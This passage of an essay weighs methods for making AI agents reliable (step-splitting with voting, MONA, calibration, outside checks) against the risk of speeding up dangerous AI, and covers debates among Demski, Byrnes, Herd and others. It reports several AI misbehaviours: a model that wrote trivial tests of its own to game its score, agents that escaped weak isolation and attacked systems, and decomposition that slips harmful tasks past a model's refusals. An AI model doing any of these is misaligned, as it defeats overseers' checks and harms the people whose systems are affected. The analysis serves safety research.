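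A check also loses much of its value if the agent controls it. In the coding experiment, the model wrote its own tests, and they were trivial, so someone other than the agent should write the invoice count. Even then, using the count as a training reward would encourage reward hacking.

### A million steps without an error

Voting uses repetition to cancel out random slips. Suppose a model gets a step right 99% of the time, and the software asks it three times and takes the majority answer. If the tries are independent, and any wrong answers agree with each other, the chance of a wrong majority is

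3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%

The 50% horizon rises from about 69 steps to about 2,300, and the model itself hasn't changed.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this much further with the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models had succeeded reliably with only five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

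The researchers gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Every call received the rules, the current position, the previous move and a simple procedure for choosing the next one, but no record of any earlier moves. It returned a move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call.

For each move, the software kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a step has one right answer with probability p and one wrong alternative, the chance of completing all s steps is

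P = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

With 99% accuracy on each move, a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle without an error. A lead of four would raise this to about 99% and require roughly one more call per move. GPT-4.1 mini made a few errors per 1,000 moves, so Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

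They also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Accuracy fell to about 90% among the longest answers, in which the model tended to reason in circles. Discarding malformed answers reduced how often the first two votes on a move were both wrong. This outside check was very simple and didn't require knowing the right move.

Shared errors weaken this kind of voting too. Suppose the model is still wrong 1% of the time, but a fifth of those errors come from steps that it gets wrong on every try. A majority vote of three is then wrong on about 0.22% of steps, more than seven times as often as with independent errors, and adding more votes can't bring the rate below 0.2%. A single such step is enough to ruin a million-step task that can't tolerate any mistakes.

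The Hanoi system came close to an error at move 10,241, which needed 18 votes. In the published wrong answers, the model had misread which end of a list was the top of a peg. Two of these answers chose the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so the software counted them separately. If it had compared only the moves, it would have combined their votes.

Voting also requires the software to compare answers before anyone acts on them. The disks existed only as text, so an outvoted answer did no damage. The billing agent can propose a command three times without running it, but it can't send three versions of an email and then keep the best one. Sometimes the agent can only find out whether an action works by taking it, and a vote after that may be too late.

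### Can forgetful parts pursue a long goal?

Meyerson and colleagues hope that dividing tasks into tiny steps will make AI safer. Each call receives little information and can affect little, which makes it easier to contain and audit. Small models can do most of the work, and calls that run separately have less opportunity to collude. In the Hanoi system, a single call could not plan beyond the next move.

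Yet the system as a whole completed a task of more than a million steps. This took surprisingly little goal-directedness, because the procedure specified exactly what each call should do. If someone had moved a disk to the wrong peg halfway through, the procedure would probably have kept producing legal moves without ever rebuilding the tower. So as long as nothing unexpected happens, a system can be extremely reliable over a long task even if it couldn't return to its goal after a disruption.

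Real projects are full of unexpected events, so some part of the system would have to decide what to do next. Meyerson and colleagues want to add such a part. In a preliminary experiment, they had calls to the model propose ways to split multiplication problems into smaller ones and vote on which to use. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. If such a method worked on a billing migration, the whole system could pursue the result for weeks even though no single call retained anything for more than a few seconds.

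The operators could at least read and edit the plan, as they could with the billing agent's plan file. Small steps would also make it harder for a model to pursue an unwanted goal of its own, because the other calls would outvote a few that acted on it. That protection would fail if most calls shared the goal, which is more likely when every call uses the same model, as in Meyerson and colleagues' work. A developer could mix different models, which they already recommend for reducing shared errors.

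Splitting a task into small steps could make matters worse when a malicious user assigns the goal. A model given the whole plan to steal customer records may refuse to help, but a call containing only "copy this table to that address" gives it much less reason to refuse. Voting would then make the copying more reliable.

Farquhar and colleagues' method has a similar limit. A MONA agent can pursue a long-range goal if its overseer approves of each step towards it. The method removes the reward for plans that work in ways the overseer doesn't understand. That should help against goals that arise by accident in training, but not against an overseer who wants something harmful.

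Developers may not choose the safer method. On the coding task, ordinary reinforcement learning produced worse programs but a higher measured score, so a company that saw only that score would have chosen the model that cheated. Even with better measurements, a company might prefer ordinary training if that training found a few valuable strategies that no overseer would have approved. Splitting work into tiny steps has a different commercial weakness, since someone must first find a way to divide the work, and for many jobs nobody knows whether a suitable way exists.

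### Does a reliability score just measure capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a test of whether a better safety score reflects anything beyond a more capable model, which matters when choosing among these methods. They collected the scores of several dozen language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's scores into a single capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

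About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A developer could raise its score on these just by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and anything below 40% counted as low.

Calibration gave opposite results depending on the measure. One measure, which looks only at the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy among chat models. For the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, it was 95.5%. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average squared errors are

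0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

The second model gets a better Brier score only because it answers more questions correctly.

This matters for the Princeton study because Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability with a Brier score, and predictability makes up a third of their overall reliability score. Replacing the first of these models with the second would raise the overall score by 0.05 even if consistency and robustness stayed the same. Some of the small improvement they found in overall reliability may therefore reflect greater accuracy.

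Their other measures would probably fare differently. The robustness scores divide an agent's accuracy under disturbance by its normal accuracy, so solving more tasks does not by itself raise them. Consistency seems least likely to track capability, since smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Compliance might well fail the test, because the most capable model from each company tended to break the fewest rules in customer-service tasks. But in AISI's simulated attacks, where the permitted routes had failed, the newer and more capable model behaved worse, so a compliance score can track capability in easy conditions but not in hard ones.

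The test also can't show a developer which repair to choose, because it compares different models rather than the same model before and after a repair. Self-correction training could pass the test and still help an agent finish a harmful project, while compliance training could fail it just because richer companies do more of it. Ren and colleagues also measured capability mostly with short questions, which reveal little about whether a model would persist at a task for a week. It would be more useful to apply each method to copies of the same model, then measure how long a task each copy can finish and whether it stops when told to.

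### The methods compared

In the table, "evidence" means that an experiment or measurement supports the entry, though often only on small tasks. "Argument" means that the entry follows from reasoning about how the method works.

| Method | Effect on reliability | Effect on long-range pursuit of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding final results | Evidence: higher measured scores, sometimes with worse work | Evidence: models learn to prepare cheats a step ahead. Argument: persistence against human limits also grows |
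| MONA | Evidence: less cheating across steps in three small tests, but less consistent work when approval is noisy | Argument: the agent pursues mainly plans that its overseer understands |
| Training to catch errors | Evidence, second-hand: large gains in mathematics | Argument: longer projects of every kind, including harmful ones |
| Calibration and abstention | Evidence: calibration has improved, but reasoning models are often worse at abstaining | Argument: little increase if the agent stops to ask, more if it resolves its doubts alone |
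| Compliance training | Evidence: fewer violations in newer models on customer-service tasks, though a monitor can miss hidden ones | Argument: weaker pursuit wherever limits block the way |
| Outside checks on results | Evidence: discarding malformed answers reduced shared errors | Argument: longer projects of every kind that the check can recognise |
| Outside limits on access, including formally verified ones | Argument: fewer serious accidents, but some legitimate jobs blocked | Argument: fewer routes to an unwanted goal |
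| Tiny steps with voting | Evidence: more than a million correct steps when the procedure is known | Evidence: forgetful parts can complete a very long task together. Argument: adding a planner would make the whole system goal-directed |

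## Should researchers worried about takeover work on reliability?

Some ways of making agents reliable add less than others to their ability to pursue unwanted goals. A researcher who fears takeover and has found one of the safer methods still has to decide whether to spend her time on it and whether to publish the result. Abram Demski thinks safety researchers should help to cure slop, even though the cure would speed up AI. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI built on the same principles as the brain, thinks it would mostly bring dangerous AI forward. They argued about this in the comments under Demski's post, *Anti-Slop Interventions?*

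### Why Demski wants to cure slop

Demski notes that AI systems already help to build their successors. He expects this help to grow, with people still at least partly involved, until someone makes a mistake that sends the process badly off course. He therefore decides whether to publish an idea by considering whether it makes such a mistake more or less likely. He cares less about whether other people would call the idea "safety" or "capabilities".

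He most fears that people will believe a false solution to the problem of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He noticed a small version of this mistake in his own work. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose mathematical proofs fooled him for a while, and the holes in o1's proofs took him longer to find. As the models got better at mathematics, their errors also became harder to spot, whether or not anything in them was trying to hide the errors.

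That was early 2025, and models have become much better at mathematics since. But a mathematician can check a proof line by line, and Demski points out that he could also ask a model for a version that a computer can check. Nobody can check a plan for controlling a superintelligence this way, so progress in mathematics doesn't show that the same models would give sound advice about safety.

He wants AI to be more "coherent", by which he means roughly four things:

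- It applies what it knows about morality to work that doesn't look moral, such as programming.
- It uses a fact in every context where the fact matters, and doesn't know it in one conversation and forget it in the next.
- It corrects its mistakes and doesn't make up reasons for them.
- It knows what it doesn't know.

The last two are close to error recovery and calibration. Demski suspects that developers could make progress on all four by borrowing from logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to statements not yet proved or disproved. He calls the whole proposal conjectural.

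Demski illustrates the stakes by imagining that somebody invents a method called "belief propagation", which gives a language model the second property on the list. In one version, the inventor keeps it secret to avoid speeding up AI. Two years later, a model called GPT7 produces superhumanly persuasive arguments for safety measures that don't work. The industry adopts them, and a few rounds of development later everyone is dead. In the other, the inventor publishes the method. AI advances faster, but GPT7's assessments of its own safety proposals are realistic, and good arguments tend to win. Demski admits that no real method is likely to be this good.

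### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes thinks "AI that produces slop" is almost another name for AI that doesn't work very well, so he argues that an AI that kills everyone, as in Demski's first story, can't be producing much slop. He also asks why slop would spoil an AI's ideas about safety but not its ideas for improving itself. If both kinds of idea sound good but don't work, the company never gets a superintelligence.

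In Byrnes's view, the danger is instead that developers will be able to build a superintelligence before they know how to make it safe. Building one of any kind is easier than building a safe one, partly because developers can do it by trial and error. If AI assistants can't solve the safety problem in time, it hardly matters whether they give a convincing wrong answer, admit that they don't know, or hide what they know, because somebody will build the superintelligence anyway. People can also convince themselves that they have solved the problem without an AI deceiving them. Byrnes gives the example of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who he thinks has already made this mistake.

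Demski replied that an AI gets much better feedback on some questions than on others. A developer can test the immediate effect of a proposed improvement within hours and discard it if it fails, so bad ideas that fail quickly do little harm. The harmful ones seem to work at first and cause trouble much later. An AI can also train on immediate results and become good at predicting them while staying bad at predicting distant ones. It could then keep making AI stronger while giving poor advice about the long-term consequences.

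Demski watched a software developer try a tool that was supposed to build whole applications from a prompt. The developer called it magic after testing it on a few simple examples, but lost enthusiasm over the next few hours and decided that the tool had been tuned to the examples people try first. Demski expects later tools to seem impressive for days, then weeks, then perhaps years, without getting any better at unfamiliar problems.

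Byrnes seems to go too far in treating slop as nearly synonymous with weakness. In the coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model's measured score rose while its programs got worse, so an AI can become more convincing without becoming more correct, at least on a small task. But Byrnes could still be right that any general cure for slop makes an AI stronger.

Demski more or less accepts that. He pictures an AI's skills as a growing area on a map, with easy tasks in the middle. If the AI handles unfamiliar problems badly, the area ends in cliffs. The AI performs superbly on everything people can easily test and fails just beyond, where they assume it is still competent. If it handles unfamiliar problems well, its skill declines gradually and people get some warning. The area would also grow much faster, which he is willing to accept.

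Byrnes then argued that making AI better at unfamiliar problems sooner has no benefit that would make up for the harm. An AI that is bad at such problems would hardly count as a superintelligence, so the improvement and its benefits have to come at some point anyway. Having the improvement early helps only if something else then delays superintelligence for a while, and if that delay would be shorter had the improvement come later. The obvious candidate is a shortage of computing power. Byrnes thinks the world already has far more of it than a superintelligence would need, though he grants that many people disagree.

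Much of their dispute therefore depends on whether computing power is scarce, which neither of them can settle. If it is, fixing slop today could give people several years with honest assistants before anything dangerous is possible. Otherwise, fixing slop may be the last important step toward dangerous AI. Byrnes adds that people who think computing power is scarce usually also think that more of it is the only way to make AI handle unfamiliar problems better, in which case outside researchers can't do much about slop.

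### A timing example

Suppose AI useful for safety research is due in month 24 and AI capable of takeover in month 30. A repair that brings both forward by three months keeps the gap at six months but leaves everyone three months less to prepare. A repair that brings the useful AI forward by six months and the dangerous AI by two widens the gap to ten months and shortens preparation by only two.

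To compare them, count preparation in months of unaided research, and suppose that useful AI multiplies the speed of safety research by m:

preparation = months until useful AI + m × months from useful to dangerous AI

| | Useful AI | Dangerous AI | Gap | Preparation if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months | 36 months |
| Both three months earlier | Month 21 | Month 27 | 6 months | 33 months |
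| Six and two months earlier | Month 18 | Month 28 | 10 months | 38 months |

If a repair brings useful AI forward by a months and dangerous AI by b months, and a is larger than b, it increases preparation whenever

m > a / (a − b)

The six-and-two repair has the same ratio as the three-to-one trade that a participant imagined under Demski's post, so both require useful AI to speed up research by more than 50%. Byrnes puts the ratio at one to one, and remarks that if safety researchers just wanted better assistants, they could all hibernate for six months. At that ratio, no speed-up is enough.

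The calculation so far treats m as fixed, which leaves out most of what Demski cares about. If assistants produce slop, researchers waste time finding the mistakes, and m might be only 1.2. Without a fix, preparation is then 31.2 months. Suppose a fix brings both dates forward by three months but raises m to 2. Preparation becomes 33 months, so the fix increases preparation even though both dates move by the same amount. Byrnes could answer that companies would have found the fix by month 24 anyway, in which case the higher m isn't a gain from the researcher's work.

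None of these figures is a measurement, and nobody has a good way to estimate how far a given repair moves either date. Preparation also helps only if companies act on it. Demski's case depends partly on the claim that it is much better for an AI to say "I don't know" than to offer convincing slop. He concedes that if the leading companies are so confident that they would ignore their own AI's doubts, sharing almost any insight with them that could make AI more capable is a bad idea.

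Suppose a company asks its AI assistant about ten safety plans, eight of which wouldn't work. A sloppy assistant approves seven of the bad plans and a better one approves three, so the better one gives four more warnings. If the company heeds half of its warnings, two fewer bad plans go ahead. If it heeds none, the work on reliability has only made AI stronger. One commenter thought the better advice wasn't worth giving up time for, because companies that want to race ahead can already find plenty of reasons to feel confident. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that companies sometimes heed a warning. But that warning was about the model's behaviour in the company's own tests, and an assistant's doubts about a system that doesn't exist yet would be easier to dismiss.

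### Catching errors and keeping to good values

Seth Herd makes the case for this work more hesitantly in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as deciding to check an argument again before relying on it. Herd cites the study by Kargupta and colleagues, which also compared how 18 models reasoned with how people reasoned when they thought aloud while solving the same problems. The people spent much more of their time on strategy. The models had many of the right habits but often failed to use them when a problem called for them, and they kept rechecking claims they had already verified. Herd concludes that developers could make quick gains in metacognition.

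Herd expects two benefits for safety, the first of which is better research assistants. An AI that could read a few hundred papers and posts on alignment, and keep track of which arguments answer which objections, could show people where they really disagree. Sceptics and optimists could each ask it where the other side has dealt with a particular argument. He thinks today's assistants would answer such questions fluently, but with mistakes that only someone who had done the reading would catch.

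The other benefit is more stable behaviour. People often feel like shouting at somebody but stop themselves. Similarly, an agent about to cheat on a software test might notice that cheating goes against most of its training and instructions. It might also become suspicious if it found itself writing a new high-priority goal into its own memory. Herd says that catching itself like this wouldn't give an agent good values but could stop a mostly good agent from drifting away from them.

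In terms of bias and variance, Herd proposes to remove an agent's lapses and keep its average behaviour, so the result depends on what that average behaviour is. For the proposal to work, noticing a problem must also change what the agent does. Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept attacking real systems even when it acknowledged the possible harm more often. Nobody had trained the model to act on such thoughts, so this doesn't refute Herd, but it shows that an agent can recognise possible harm and still go ahead.

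Herd himself writes that he isn't advocating this work. He hesitated to publish because even a small speed-up could be disastrous, just as a small advantage for alignment could be decisive. He also warns that better error-catching might hide an AI's bad aims and so reduce people's effort on alignment. He expects the techniques to work up to roughly human level and probably to fail soon after, and he doesn't know whether the gains in self-correction would outpace the gains in capability that they bring. He published because others were already doing the work and because he sees no better option that companies are likely to take.

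One commenter pointed out that people often reward slop because they like the answers. Better self-checking might then reduce slop in programming, where a wrong answer fails a test, but hardly reduce it in conversation. Herd agreed that the motive to flatter would remain, but he expects AI to become more valuable as a replacement for workers than as a chatbot, and employers need correct answers. Safety advice is more like conversation than programming, however, so better self-checking might do little to reduce slop there.

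Another commenter doubted that these skills would carry over to new subjects, because the signals inside a model that predict whether its answer is right don't always work on other kinds of problems than those they were fitted to. The same commenter questioned whether anyone would believe an AI that advised slowing down, since critics could easily claim that its makers had trained it to say so. A third feared that an AI skilled at examining its own thoughts would develop a sense of self and try to preserve it. Herd accepts that capable systems will come to understand themselves, but considers self-awareness a small part of the skill he means.

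### What companies would do anyway

Herd expects error-catching to have a lot of commercial appeal, because customers will pay for dependable work and because it gets more out of a model a company has already trained. Consistent with this, OpenAI advertises GPT-6.2 Astra's repeatability. A commenter on Demski's post guessed that if somebody built benchmarks for Demski's four properties, and enough money depended on the scores, AI would beat people on them within a year or two. Another commenter was founding a company to reduce slop.

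If companies would soon have found a fix anyway, a safety researcher who publishes it does little harm or good. The main downside may then be that she could have spent the time on a problem that companies neglect.

But companies haven't made every improvement that customers might want. Rabanser and colleagues found little improvement in consistency, and reasoning models are often worse than ordinary ones at abstaining. Commercial pressure works best on faults that customers notice quickly and dislike. A customer who receives a wrong invoice complains that week, but someone who gets a pleasant, mistaken answer to a research question may never find out, and may even give it a good rating.

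Safety researchers therefore probably contribute most by working on faults that take months to show or that users enjoy, which are also the faults Demski fears. They would contribute little by helping a billing agent make fewer mistakes. Even when they work on the neglected faults, they may find it hard to avoid speeding up AI in general. One participant in the discussion suggested that an outsider could get a company's attention by showing a more than tenfold gain in efficiency on a small model. A company would certainly notice, but this is also the kind of result Byrnes would least like to see published.

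### The precedent of human feedback

Safety researchers have already had this argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first model. Researchers worried about AI risk helped develop RLHF, and it later helped turn language models into products that follow instructions fairly reliably.

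In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) stands by his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, and isn't persuaded that the research did more harm than good. He thought RLHF had little effect on companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A critic found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, since he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He blamed ChatGPT for starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and guessed that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities.

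The comparison with GPT-3 is rough, since ChatGPT also used a newer underlying model and was free for anybody to try. The $10 billion figure is one person's guess. Defenders of the research also doubted that it mattered much who did it first. The team behind ChatGPT already specialised in reinforcement learning, had moved to language models after GPT-3 did well, and would probably have arrived at this method or one equally good.

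Both sides could be partly right. Other people might well have developed RLHF anyway, but its early arrival could still have mattered because it started a race sooner. If so, most of the harm came through money and publicity, and could not have been seen by measuring how much RLHF improved the model. Reliability research could have a similar effect. Many companies hold back from using agents because they can't trust them, so a fix that persuaded them to start could attract far more investment than its effect on benchmarks would suggest.

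Human feedback can also contribute to slop, because a model rewarded for answers that please people can learn to please them when it should correct them. Demski suspects that current training methods encourage flattery and convincing answers. If so, a method that some researchers developed for safety may have worsened the problem he now wants safety researchers to solve. But earlier researchers had struggled to see how to write human values into a reward at all, and companies now routinely train models to learn at least some preferences from people.

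Christiano thinks alignment research should address real alignment problems, and that people shouldn't treat progress on a technique such as RLHF as progress on alignment just because the two are loosely associated. Some went further and proposed leaving ordinary RLHF to companies, which needed it for their products, while safety researchers studied the problems it would not solve. Others answered that safety researchers might take RLHF in directions companies wouldn't bother with, as Redwood Research did when it tried to make its reward model's error extremely small. A similar division would suit reliability, with companies raising an agent's success rate from 90% to 95% and safety researchers studying the failures that remain when an agent does well on every commercial test.

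### If takeover is the wrong guide

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think fear of takeover should set the priorities. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Kapoor also co-wrote the Princeton study of agent reliability, and he and Narayanan expect slow adoption partly because AI is unreliable.

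They see reliability as central to safety because it determines what people can sensibly let an AI do. They argue that an AI would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that a system that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would fail at the minor jobs long before then. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and they think estimates of the chance of extinction are too poorly founded to guide policy. They would rather make institutions resilient to many kinds of failure, and control AI with familiar engineering methods such as monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs.

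The incidents of 2026 weaken one part of this argument, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face hadn't earned anybody's trust in minor jobs and used access that nobody meant to give them. A record of good behaviour is also less reassuring if agents can recognise tests. But the agents got out through badly configured environments and weak isolation, which Narayanan and Kapoor's methods are meant to prevent. Someone much more worried about takeover than they are could still adopt most of those methods.

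The essay is less useful to a researcher who already thinks takeover is likely enough to worry about. It explains why society should want reliable agents, but it doesn't compare a repair's benefits with the risk that the repair brings forward a catastrophe, because it gives that risk very little weight.

### What to fund, publish and leave alone

If a researcher does find a form of belief propagation that takes little compute, Demski would want her to publish it and approach the large AI companies early, since training runs keep getting more expensive and outsiders will find it harder to influence them. He would also fund work on the causes of slop, and expects that just making current models larger won't remove them. He would avoid any fix that made an AI much more likely to scheme, that is, to feign good behaviour while pursuing its own aims.

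Byrnes would tell a researcher worried about takeover to leave reliability to the people already paid to work on it and find something else useful to do. He does favour using weak AI to help with reasoning, provided it offers no easy route to dangerous AI. One of his examples is JargonBot, which explains technical terms on the forum LessWrong. It helps safety researchers a little and adds almost nothing to the danger. His objection also wouldn't apply to external limits on what an agent can reach, because they don't improve the agent's understanding.

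A more cautious participant in the same discussion would let the researcher work on the idea as long as she kept it secret. She could show it to a few trusted people, and could give it to the leading companies if they made a serious joint effort on alignment with only months left before competition became hard to restrain. Even then, he expects the idea to leak within about a year. He would happily publish material that helps people reason better, although AI could learn from it too. Demski thinks waiting so long would leave her with no influence.

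Herd published his own ideas in a similar position, so he might well tell a researcher worried about takeover to publish if her work would improve AI's error-catching faster than its other abilities. He would fund the work only as part of a mixture of alignment methods, and he still says that developing such AI quickly is highly dangerous. Hägele and colleagues would spend more of the money on research into bad rewards and badly specified goals, which greater consistency doesn't fix.

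Narayanan and Kapoor would find this decision the easiest. They would presumably want the researcher to publish her method along with evidence of how often it fails, and want companies to try it first where mistakes do little harm. They would fund better measurement, monitoring and the ability to recover from accidents. They would avoid policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would concentrate power and make society more fragile.
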